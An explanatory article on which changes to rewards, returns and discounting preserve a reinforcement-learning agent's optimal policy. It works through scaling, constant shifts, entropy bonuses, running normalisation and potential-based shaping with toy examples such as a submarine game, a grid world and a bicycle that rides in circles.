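# Which changes to rewards and returns preserve an agent's optimal policy

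## Rewards, returns and what it means to preserve the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, which in a video game is usually the points just scored. Developers rarely use those points unchanged. They may multiply or shift them, cap large ones, add bonuses for promising moves, or give less weight to later points. Some of these changes leave the best way of playing unchanged, others alter it, and the effect of many depends on the game.

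Much of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, an old home console that researchers emulate. They judge an agent by its raw score, the points the game awards. The agent learns from its training objective, the quantity the learning algorithm maximises after all changes to rewards and returns. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many agents built on neural networks do not directly optimise the objective researchers use to evaluate them.

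### A small submarine game

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a formal description of a task. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, rewards, and a discount factor. A made-up game much simpler than any Atari game has all of these parts.

A submarine starts just below the surface. At each step it can fire, surface or dive. At the start, firing hits a fish for 20 points and surfacing picks up a buoy for 30 points, and either action ends the round. Each dive takes the submarine down one level. The first three dives earn no points, and the fourth reaches a wreck worth 100 points and ends the round. Firing or surfacing on the way down ends the round with no points.

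The states are the four depths plus an end state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto) requires a state to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, and here the depth is enough. In real Atari games, a single screen is not enough because it does not show which way a ball is moving, so agents usually receive the last four observations together. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) argues that the benchmark is a partially observable process. The software settings also determine when an episode ends. Some libraries end it by default when the player loses a life, others only at game over, and Castro found that this choice can change an agent's results a great deal.

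The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory, each weighted by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The reward of 100 for the wreck comes on the fourth step, so with γ = 0.9 it contributes 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

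A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always dive" has a return of 72.9, "surface at once" has a return of 30, and "fire at once" has a return of 20. A policy that chooses between surfacing and firing with equal probability has an expected return of 25. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and a task may have several if they tie. The policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by expected return.

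The Q-value is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. Diving at the start has a Q-value of 72.9 if the submarine keeps diving. If it picks its later actions at random, the chance of three more dives is 1 in 27 and the Q-value falls to 2.7. An agent that is just starting to learn and acts at random below the first level can therefore estimate all its Q-values correctly and still settle on surfacing (30) over diving (2.7).

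### Where a change can enter

A reward transformation changes the reward at each step, before the rewards are summed. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 15 for every shot to make the submarine livelier. Firing at the start now yields 35.

A return transformation acts on the sum of rewards, or on the agent's estimate of it. The same function can have different effects when applied to each reward and when applied to the return. For example, a game might pay 100 points either in one lump or as 36 and then 64, with no discounting. Taking the square root of each reward gives 10 for the lump and 6 + 8 = 14 for the instalments, so the instalments have the higher return. Taking the square root of the total gives 10 in both cases.

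Agents do not normally see the full return while they learn. They keep an estimate of it, V, and correct V using the error r + γV(next state) − V(current state). A developer could apply a scaling factor at several points in this process, and *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) lists rewards, targets, errors, losses, gradients and parameter updates. Many of these choices are equivalent in a plain agent, but they stop being equivalent once the agent caps its gradients or uses an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Schaul and colleagues chose to divide the errors so that the estimates stay in the units of the original task.

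Changing the discount factor can also change the optimal policy. If γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the wreck is worth 0.5³ × 100 = 12.5 at the start, less than the buoy, so the optimal policy changes even though every reward stays the same. Textbooks often define γ as part of the task, which would make this a new task. Castro treats optimality as relative to the agent's γ, which is more useful for Atari because researchers report the undiscounted score whatever discount factor the agent trained with.

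| Policy | Raw score | Return, γ = 0.9 | With firing bonus, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dive | 100 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 12.5 |
| Surface at once | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fire at once | 20 | 20 | 35 | 20 |

### Three strengths of preservation

The weakest form of preservation keeps the set of optimal policies the same. The firing bonus does this because diving is still the best action at every depth. An agent that solves the game completely therefore plays as it would have without the bonus.

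The bonus does not preserve the policy ordering, because firing now ranks above surfacing. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish preserving the ordering from preserving the optimal policies. They note that rewards that order all policies alike must have the same optimal policies, but rewards that share optimal policies may rank the other policies differently.

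*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the designer simplifies this to 1 for each room. Cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both rewards. However, the simplified reward ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), even though cleaning only the kitchen has the higher true reward (3 against 2.5).

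Skalse and colleagues also prove that, if policies may randomise, any two reward functions either order all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite ways, unless one of them rates all policies as equal. So a change that makes only some differently ranked policies tie must also reverse the order of others.

The submarine example shows why. If the wreck's reward is cut from 100 points to 50, the three fixed routes keep their order, with diving all the way worth about 36.5, surfacing 30 and firing 20. But a policy that tosses a coin at the start between diving all the way and firing falls from 46.5, well above surfacing, to 28.2, below it. Such mixtures are not unusual, since agents randomise while they explore. The theorem does have a limit, acknowledged in the paper. Even if the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, training may never move from one policy to the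 other.

The ranking of policies below the top matters because agents often settle on a policy that isn't optimal. Skalse and colleagues point out that one cannot assume a learning algorithm will find an optimal policy. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), therefore calls it prudent to preserve the entire order. If a submarine agent never finds the wreck, it will settle for the best of what it has found, which is the buoy (30 points) without the bonus but the fish (20 points) with it.

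The strongest property is that a given algorithm, trained for a given time, ends up behaving the same. Keeping the ordering of policies identical does not guarantee this. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies every expected return by that constant, so the ordering stays the same. Hessel and colleagues tested this scaling on a chain of nine states. The agent starts in the middle. Each move to the left gives a reward of -1, moves to the right give larger rewards the further along they are, and reaching the right-hand end adds a reward of 9.

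Hessel and colleagues trained 20 copies of a simple actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate side by side, for 5,000 steps each. Performance, measured in the original rewards, fell rapidly when the scaling constant was much smaller or much larger than 1. This happened because the agent shifts its policy by a step proportional to the return, so rewards 100 times larger have roughly the effect of a learning rate 100 times larger. Retuning the learning rate could restore performance in this tiny problem, but they warn that this is not enough for larger ones.

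*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) contains a similar result for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control tasks such as simulated walking. In one example, multiplying the rewards by a factor below 0.01 made the agent fail to learn at all, even though the optimal policies stayed the same. Adding layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales signals inside the network, changed the effect of the reward scale, which suggests that the failure came from the network and its training method.

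### One environment or every environment

The firing bonus is harmless only because the wreck is valuable and easy to reach. A current could make the same bonus harmful by changing only the transition probabilities, not the points. If each dive succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends the round with nothing, all four dives succeed 24% of the time, and diving is worth about 17.5. Surfacing is then the best policy under the original rewards, but firing is best with the bonus, so even a perfect learner scores 20 instead of 30.

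Any claim that a change preserves the optimal policy must therefore specify which environments it covers. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found that only positive linear transformations and potential-based shaping, a special kind of added reward, are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when nothing is known about the environment. Other changes may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the particular MDP.

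In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) consider an intermediate case, in which a developer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as diagonal steps on a grid, but knows nothing about the probabilities of the others. They ask which added rewards keep the optimal policies for every base reward and every environment that fits this knowledge. Provided the agent could in principle control which of the possible next states it reaches, such an added reward must contribute the same amount to every infinite trajectory from a given starting state, so it also preserves the policy ordering. Preserving the optimal policies can be a much weaker requirement than preserving the ordering in a single game, but the two are equivalent for added rewards that must work across all these base rewards and environments.

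A guarantee for one environment may be enough for someone training an agent on one game, but it is hard to check. Verifying that the bonus preserved the submarine's optimal policy required a full list of returns. A developer who had such a list for an Atari game could use it to find the best policy without training an agent.

### Why developers change rewards anyway

The main reason is that Atari games differ in scale. They award points in very different amounts, and they also differ in how often they award them and how long they last. Across 57 games, Schaul and colleagues found that scores varied by many orders of magnitude. Training losses, which measure the size of the agent's errors, could differ by a factor of 10 billion between games and also shifted substantially during training.

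In many algorithms, the size of each update grows in proportion to the returns. A learning rate that suits a game with errors around 1 will produce steps 10,000 times larger in a game with errors around 10,000, and the network's weights will fluctuate instead of settling. Researchers who want one agent to play all 57 games with the same settings therefore have to bring the returns to a more similar scale. The best-known method, which the 2015 Deep Q-Network (DQN) made standard, clips every reward to the range from −1 to +1.

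Rare rewards are the other problem. A submarine that picks its moves at random reaches the wreck in 1 round out of 81. If the wreck lay ten dives down instead of four, reaching it would take about 59,000 rounds on average, and until the first success the agent would have no evidence that diving was useful. Extra rewards along the way can shorten the search, but how much they help varies enormously, even among those that preserve the optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as starting the agent with different Q-values. If the starting values are too low, the search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments.

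Sutton and Barto object to this use of rewards in general. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they say the reward should specify the agent's goal and advise against using it to teach the agent how to reach that goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture pieces but lose the game. They would put that kind of guidance into the initial policy or initial value estimates instead.

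The objection is reasonable, but training an agent on exactly the objective one cares about can also give worse results. On the nine-state chain, Hessel and colleagues got the best results with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9, and values closer to 1 did worse, even though they measured performance by undiscounted average reward per step. An agent with limited experience may score higher on the true objective by training on a different one that it can learn.

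### How the score can fall while training succeeds

In the submarine example with the firing bonus, the training log shows the average return per round rising to 35 and levelling off, as it would in a successful run. Without the bonus, the same agent, equally unable to find the wreck, would have levelled off at 30. The bonus therefore looks like an improvement in the log, although it lowered the agent's raw score from 30 points to 20.

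The program worked as designed, and the algorithm maximised the discounted sum of the numbers it received. Unless the developer records the raw points before any transformation, the run will contain no record of the loss.

Comparing the proxy reward with the true reward early in training doesn't help much either. Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe published training curves in which the two rise together for a while, until the true reward suddenly collapses and the proxy keeps climbing. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards in a range of environments and found this kind of failure in 5 of 9 settings.

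## Multiplying rewards and adding a constant: a grid world with exits

The simplest changes a developer can make to rewards are to multiply them all by a constant or to add a constant to each. Multiplying by a positive number preserves the optimal policy, at least for an agent that only maximises expected return. Adding a constant often changes the optimal policy, because an agent that can influence how long an episode lasts also influences how many times it collects the constant.

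### Multiplying by a constant

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by c. The return of any trajectory becomes

cr₁ + γcr₂ + γ²cr₃ + … = c(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = cG

Multiplying every reward by c doesn't change how likely each trajectory is under a given policy, so it multiplies every policy's expected return by c. If c is positive, the policies keep the same ranking. This result holds for any environment, discount factor and episode length, and it covers policies that randomise.

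Multiplying rewards by c = 0 makes all policies tie, so even the worst becomes optimal. A negative c reverses the ranking of policies. In the submarine game, multiplying by −1 makes the wreck worth −72.9 and the buoy −30, so the best policy becomes diving one level and then surfacing, which ends the round with 0.

### Adding a constant

Now suppose the developer adds c to every reward. If the task never ends, the added constants contribute c/(1 − γ), the familiar sum for an endless reward. This amount is the same for every policy, so the ordering stays as it was. If an episode lasts T steps, the sum stops early:

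c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, adding c = 1 to every reward raises the return of a one-step episode by 1, a four-step episode by 3.439, and an endless episode by 10. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative constant favours short ones. Adding a constant preserves the optimal policy if all episodes have the same length whatever the agent does, for example because only a fixed time limit ends them.

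If we add −20 to each reward in the submarine game, the return is 30 − 20 = 10 for surfacing and 72.9 − 68.8 = 4.1 for the four-step dive to the wreck, so surfacing becomes optimal. The optimal policy changes at a constant of about −17.6.

*Dynamic Programming*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, uses an undiscounted 4×4 grid in which the only reward is a constant −1 for every move until the agent reaches a terminal square. The best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 1 to each reward makes every policy's return zero, so all policies are equally good. If we add 2 instead, each move gives +1, and the best policy is to keep moving forever without reaching a terminal square.

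In the formal setting of Skalse and colleagues, an episode that has ended continues forever in a terminal state with reward 0. Adding c only to the steps before the end is therefore not a uniform shift, because it leaves out all the steps after it. A developer can correct this by adding the missing amount, γc/(1 − γ), to the reward on the last step. For the submarine with c = −20, that amount is −180, which gives a return of −170 for surfacing and −127.1 for diving. The gap is 42.9, the same as before the change.

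Papers don't always state this condition. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) train robot arms from demonstrations and normalise the rewards, arguing that affine transformations leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, which is the discounted sum of a constant c over a task that never ends. But they define trajectories as finite, and one of their test tasks is FrozenLake, a grid where the agent should reach a goal in as few steps as possible while avoiding unsafe squares.

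As stated, the lemma is false for such tasks. Suppose an agent moves reliably around a grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else gives 0. If the agent can wander safely without a time limit, its best policy is never to reach the goal once the added constant c exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, however close the goal is. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is just over 0.01. Puranic and colleagues report success rates between 96% and 100% in their final tests, so their rewards evidently did no serious harm, but they did not compare shifted rewards with unshifted ones.

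The same problem can arise when a developer adds a small bonus to each step to encourage progress. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for grid puzzles. They warn that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delayed endings. Their software flags cases where the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent completes fewer than 20% of its tasks. They treat this as a rule of thumb, not as proof that the agent is exploiting the bonus.

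### The 4×3 grid world

The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a small grid world to show how much a per-step constant can matter. The grid is four squares wide and three high, with squares numbered by column and then row from the bottom left. The agent starts at (1,1). There is a wall at (2,2), a good exit worth +1 at (4,3) and a bad exit worth −1 directly below it at (4,2). Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into the wall or the edge stays where it is. Each step in a non-exit square gives a reward of −0.04, and there is no discounting.

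Changing the −0.04 to some other number has the same effect as adding a constant to every reward. The exit rewards should change too, but each finished episode contains exactly one exit, so changing them would add the same amount to every finished episode's return. For example, Hahsler's code in *MDP* applies the −0.04 to moves between ordinary squares but not to the final move into an exit, so each finished episode incurs it one time fewer. The expected return from the start rises from 0.705 to 0.745, and the best policy stays the same.

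Unlike multiplying rewards by a positive number, adding a constant to the reward at each step can change the optimal policy. Solving the equations for the optimal policy again, with γ = 1, gives nine values of the constant at which the best move in some square changes.

| Step reward | Square | Best move just below this value | Best move just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6497 | (3,2) | Right, into the bad exit | Up |
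| −1.5643 | (3,1) | Right | Up |
| −0.7311 | (1,1), the start | Right | Up |
| −0.4526 | (4,1) | Up, into the bad exit | Left |
| −0.0850 | (2,1) | Right | Left |
| −0.0448 | (3,1) | Up | Left |
| −0.0274 | (3,2) | Up | Left, against the wall |
| −0.0221 | (4,1) | Left | Down, against the edge |
| 0 | All | Make for the good exit | Never leave |

These nine values separate ten ranges, matching the textbook, which shows policies for four ranges and mentions six others. Two of its printed boundaries, −1.6284 and −0.4278, look slightly wrong and should be −1.6497 and −0.4526. The lecture notes by Gao (2021), *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, repeat the −1.6284 and recommend heading for the good exit from (3,2) at any step reward below it. At a step reward of −2, however, that move has an expected return of −3.84, which is worse than the −3.57 from stepping straight into the bad exit.

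When the step reward is below −1.6497, the penalty for each step is so large that the agent takes the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. As the penalty shrinks, the agent accepts longer routes to reduce its risk of entering the −1 exit. Between −0.0221 and 0, it takes no such risk. At (3,2), beside the −1 exit, it pushes against the wall until it slips up or down, because that is the only move that can't slip into the exit. Above 0, it never leaves, since every further step adds to its return.

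Training the agent with one step reward and scoring it with the original −0.04 shows how much these changes hurt its performance. The table gives the exact results for an optimal agent that starts at (1,1).

| Step reward in training | Ends in the bad exit | Average steps | Average score at −0.04 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 89% | 5.0 | −0.981 |
| −0.2 | 2.7% | 6.4 | 0.691 |
| −0.04 | 1.4% | 6.7 | 0.705 |
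| −0.01 | 0% | 7.7 | 0.693 |
| +0.01 | Never ends | No limit | Falls without limit |

An agent trained at −2 has learned its task perfectly. Its expected training return is −10.8, while the policy that is best at −0.04 would get only −12.4 under the same rewards. But the agent's score is far lower than that policy's, because the agent ends nine out of ten games in the bad exit.

The last two columns also explain the boundary for (3,2) in the first table. Compared with the best policy at a step reward of −0.04, the policy that takes no risk raises the average exit reward from 0.9726 to 1 but needs almost exactly one more step. It is therefore better if the penalty per step is less than the difference, about 0.0274. Changing the step reward from −0.04 to −0.045 changes the best move at (3,1), but this doesn't affect an agent that starts at (1,1) and follows the optimal policy, because it never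 reaches (3,1).

Discounting changes the step reward above which staying forever is best, but such a threshold still exists. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 100 times the step reward, so leaving by the good exit remains best until the step reward reaches 0.01.

Multiplying the exit rewards and the step reward by 10 still preserves the optimal policy, because every reward is scaled equally. But if a developer raises the exit rewards to ±10 and forgets to scale the step reward of −0.04, the result is equivalent to exit rewards of ±1 with a step reward of −0.004, and the agent switches to the policy that takes no risk.

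### When the agent is also rewarded for randomness

The proof for scaling assumed that the agent maximises only expected return. Many algorithms also reward randomness, usually to keep the agent exploring. They measure randomness by entropy, which is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and about 0.69 when it chooses evenly between two. These algorithms replace the reward r at each step with r + αH, where H is the entropy of the policy in the current state and α is the entropy weight.

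If the developer multiplies the rewards by c and leaves α alone, this becomes

cr + αH = c(r + (α/c)H)

The factor c outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best, but the entropy weight inside them has changed. Multiplying rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the entropy weight by 10, so the agent becomes less random.

The best policy under such an objective is a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q includes the value of future entropy and β = 1/α is the inverse temperature. In a state with two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ, the agent takes the higher-valued action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). With β = 1, this probability is 0.731 for a gap of 1 and 0.99995 for a gap of 10.

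Scaling can even change which action the agent prefers. For example, an agent might choose between taking a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, and entering a hall with ten doors, each of which ends the game with no points. With α = 1 and no discounting, having ten doors to choose from is worth ln 10, about 2.3, so the agent takes the coin only 21% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the coin worth 10 points, and the agent then takes it 99.95% of the time.

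Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues shows that only two kinds of change to the reward leave such a policy exactly as it was. One is potential-based shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Scaling is not one of them. The theorem also covers Boltzmann-rational policies, which apply a softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-values. For those policies, scaling never changes which action is most likely, only how much more likely it is.

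This reverses the earlier result. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c is potential-based shaping with potential Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so it doesn't affect entropy-seeking agents, although scaling does. In tasks with terminal states, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be 0 in those states, so this constant potential no longer qualifies.

A second difficulty for Puranic and colleagues is that they trained with soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy reward. They scaled the rewards for their reaching tasks to the range from −1 to +1, and scaling changes this algorithm's optimal policy unless the entropy weight changes along with the rewards. Some versions of soft actor-critic adjust the weight automatically to hold entropy near a target, which can compensate for the scaling.

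### Dividing by a running standard deviation

Developers rarely know the right scale in advance, so many programs estimate it during training. This is common in code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. A typical version keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards, tracks the standard deviation σ of that sum over all the steps so far, and divides each new reward by σ. It usually does not subtract the mean, which is sensible because doing so would add a constant to every reward and favour shorter or longer episodes.

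At any moment, 1/σ is a positive factor, so scaling by it preserves the ordering of policies. If σ converges, the final objective is a rescaling of the original one. Late in training, σ changes slowly. After a million steps, a single value 100 standard deviations from the mean raises it by only about 0.5%.

The agent can rank actions wrongly when σ changes faster than its value estimates, for instance early in training or after it discovers a much richer part of a game. Suppose the submarine's wreck holds only 30 points, the same as the buoy. At the start, diving to the wreck is worth 21.9 and surfacing is worth 30. With σ = 10, these values become 2.19 and 3, so the agent correctly prefers surfacing. If σ then jumps to 40, the reward for surfacing drops to 0.75 at once, but the estimate for diving stays near 2.19 because it depends on values the agent learned earlier. Diving looks better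 until those values adjust to the new scale. Pop-Art, a method for normalising an agent's learning targets, avoids this lag by correcting the network's output whenever the scale changes.

With an entropy reward, the drift in σ still affects the policy after the estimates have adjusted to it. Dividing rewards by σ has the same effect as multiplying the entropy weight by σ. With α = 1, an agent choosing between two actions that differ by 10 raw points picks the better one with probability 0.99995 when σ is 1, but only 0.731 when σ is 10. The same entropy setting can therefore make an agent's play more random again as it improves and its returns spread out. PPO code often, but not always, includes an entropy term. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in their grid puzzles and 0 for simulated robots. Many PPO programs also rescale their estimates of how much better each action is than average,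 which cancels part of the effect.

The normalised return is also a poor measure of progress. If an agent's score rises from 100 to 400 while σ rises from 50 to 200, the normalised return stays at 2, so the training curve looks flat even though the score has quadrupled. A falling σ can also raise the curve while the score stays the same.

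## Adding a shaping reward: the bicycle that rode in circles

A per-step constant rewards every move equally, but developers more often want to reward particular moves, such as those that bring the agent closer to its goal. Researchers call this extra reward a shaping reward, after a method of training animals. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. A trainer can keep adjusting these rewards by eye, but Parr doubts that this is practical with robots and algorithms.

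Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and, at the same time, learn to ride it to a particular place. At first, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the roughly half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

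To stop the circling, an agent that earns points for approaching the goal must also lose points for moving away from it. The right size for that loss depends on the discount factor.

Parr instead attributes the circles to a reward for balancing, which can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal if turning towards it risks a fall. That would be a different mistake, closer to giving a positive reward for each step in the grid world, and it doesn't match Randløv and Alstrøm's own description.

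Ng, Harada and Russell report a similar failure in robot soccer, which Parr also describes. The designers wanted the robot to score, so they added a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrated" next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score. If a touch were worth 1 point and a goal 10, eleven touches would earn more than a goal, and a robot standing beside the ball could make them in seconds.

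### A loop that pays on every lap

A circular track with four positions is enough to reproduce the bicycle's behaviour. The bicycle rides from South to East to North, where it can either turn off to the goal or continue through West back to South. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 and ends the ride, and no other step earns a reward. The goal is 30 metres from South, about 20 from East and West, and 10 from North. With γ = 0.9, riding from South to the goal has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and circling forever has a return of 0.

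Now a developer adds 4 points for every step that brings the bicycle closer to the goal. Each lap contains two such steps, and the two steps back carry no penalty. The first lap returns 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, and circling forever returns 7.6/(1 − 0.9⁴), about 22.1. Riding to the goal earns three bonuses and the original 10 points, for a return of 18.9. Circling is therefore optimal, and an agent that learns this task perfectly has a raw score of 0 instead of 10. Any bonus above about 2.9 points has the same effect.

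### Potential-based shaping

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a general way to avoid such loops. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds this term to each reward:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Wiewiora compares the potential to a landscape. Roughly speaking, the agent earns points for going uphill and loses them for going downhill. According to the theorem, the same policies are optimal with or without the added term.

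The proof only requires adding up the extra terms. For an endless trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms for every later state cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀) wherever the agent goes. Shaping therefore changes the Q-value of each action a in state s from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted number is the same for every action in a state, so the best action there doesn't change.

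Ng and colleagues prove the theorem from the Bellman equation, which expresses each optimal Q-value in terms of the reward and the best Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task.

The sum is the same for every policy, so potential-based shaping leaves the difference in return between any two policies unchanged and therefore preserves their ordering. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls 0.5 short in the original.

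For the circular track, let the potential be 0 at South, 4 at East and West, 8 at North, and 0 once the ride ends.

| Step or route | Original reward | With 4 points for approaching | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| South to East | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| East to North | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| North to West | 0 | 0 | −4.4 |
| West to South | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| North to the goal | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Return from South, circling forever | 0 | 22.1 | 0 |
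| Return from South, riding to the goal | 8.1 | 18.9 | 8.1 |

The bicycle is still rewarded early for heading to North, but a complete lap now has a return of 3.6 + 2.88 − 3.564 − 2.916 = 0. Entering the goal yields only 2 points, because the 8 points of potential at North are subtracted. Entering is still the right choice, since circling forever from North has a return of −8.

The same method would work for the soccer robot. If having the ball raises the potential by 1, the robot earns about a point when it gets the ball and loses a point when it loses the ball, so touching the ball repeatedly no longer earns anything.

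### Other bonuses can be harmless, but not everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. For any added term that isn't potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and original rewards for which a policy that is optimal with the term is not optimal without it.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be harmless. If the goal on the circular track were worth 100 points instead of 10, riding to it would have a return of 91.8 with the 4-point bonus in place, far above the 22.1 for circling. The firing bonus in the submarine game isn't potential-based, because it depends on the action and not just on the states before and after it. It was harmless in still water but harmful in a current. The converse means that a developer who knows nothing about the environment can't rule out harm from such a bonus.

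Parr explains that in undiscounted tasks, a safe term must add up to zero around every loop. If the term adds 0.1 points per lap of some loop, one can construct a task in which laps originally earn nothing and leaving earns 1 point, so eleven laps now earn more than leaving. If the term subtracts 0.1 points per lap, one can construct a task in which each lap originally earns 0.05 points, so the term makes the agent give up a loop that was worth repeating.

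The original proofs construct such tasks by hand. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, instead writes the search for the best policy as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the discounted counts of each action the agent takes in each state. If the added reward is potential-based, the unknowns cancel out of its contribution to the sum, leaving a constant equal to minus the average potential of the starting state. With other added rewards, the unknowns generally remain, and whether the optimal policy changes depends on the transition probabilities. If the environment is known, more reward changes preserve the optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues have characterised the full set.

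### Conditions on the discount factor, the potential and the exits

The shaping rewards cancel only if the shaping term uses the same γ as the agent. Parr notes that developers sometimes leave γ out and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). On the circular track, the agent would then gain 4 points for each step closer and lose 4 for each step away. A lap from South would still be worth about 1.4, because the gains come first and are discounted less than the losses.

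That amount is too small to change the optimal policy here, but a larger potential can. Suppose the potential at North is 12 and the bicycle can also wait there. Entering the goal gives 10 − 12 = −2. If the developer leaves out γ, waiting gives 0, so the bicycle waits forever. In the correct form, each step of waiting gives −0.1 × 12 = −1.2, for a discounted total of −12 over an endless wait. Entering the goal is then better by 10 points, as in the original task. Leaving out γ adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for every state the agent enters.

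The potential must also be bounded, meaning that its size never exceeds some fixed number. This is always true if there are finitely many states. In an endless corridor, however, the potential could start at 1 and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 with every step outwards. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is then 0 for walking outwards and −0.1 per step for standing still at the start, or −1 in total. Suppose the original reward is 0.05 per step for standing still, or 0.5 in total, and 0 for walking. Standing still is the best policy before shaping, but after shaping its return is −0.5, which is worse than the return of 0 from walking outwards forever.

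Episodes that end need more care, because the cancellation stops early. After N steps, the added terms sum to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where s_N is the final state. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, but the other term depends on where and when the agent finishes. Grześ gives an example with two exits, each one step away from a state with potential 0.

| Exit | Original reward | Potential | Shaped reward, γ = 0.9 | Shaped reward with exit potential 0 |
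|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

With these potentials, the agent chooses the worthless exit whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.101). Treating the potential of the final state as 0 fixes this. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last step, but that does not work, because the potential of the state just before the exit then remains in the sum.

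The −180 correction for the submarine in the previous section follows from the same rule. Adding −20 to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of 200 in every state, since 0.9 × 200 − 200 = −20. The potential after the end is 0, so the shaping term on the last step is 0.9 × 0 − 200 = −200, which is the usual −20 plus the −180 correction.

Without discounting, giving every exit the same nonzero potential is harmless, because it adds the same amount to every finished episode. With discounting, the amount depends on the episode's length. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100 at every exit, a two-step route gains 81 points and a ten-step route about 35, so the shaping favours short routes.

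Grześ applies the rule to any state where a trajectory stops, including one where a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it. Applying the rule at a time limit is right for programs that count everything after the cut-off as 0. Other programs add an estimate of the last state's value at a time limit, because the task would have continued. These programs should keep the state's usual potential, since their estimate already has Φ subtracted from it. Capping large shaping terms also breaks the cancellation, because the agent may no longer lose all the shaping reward it gained.

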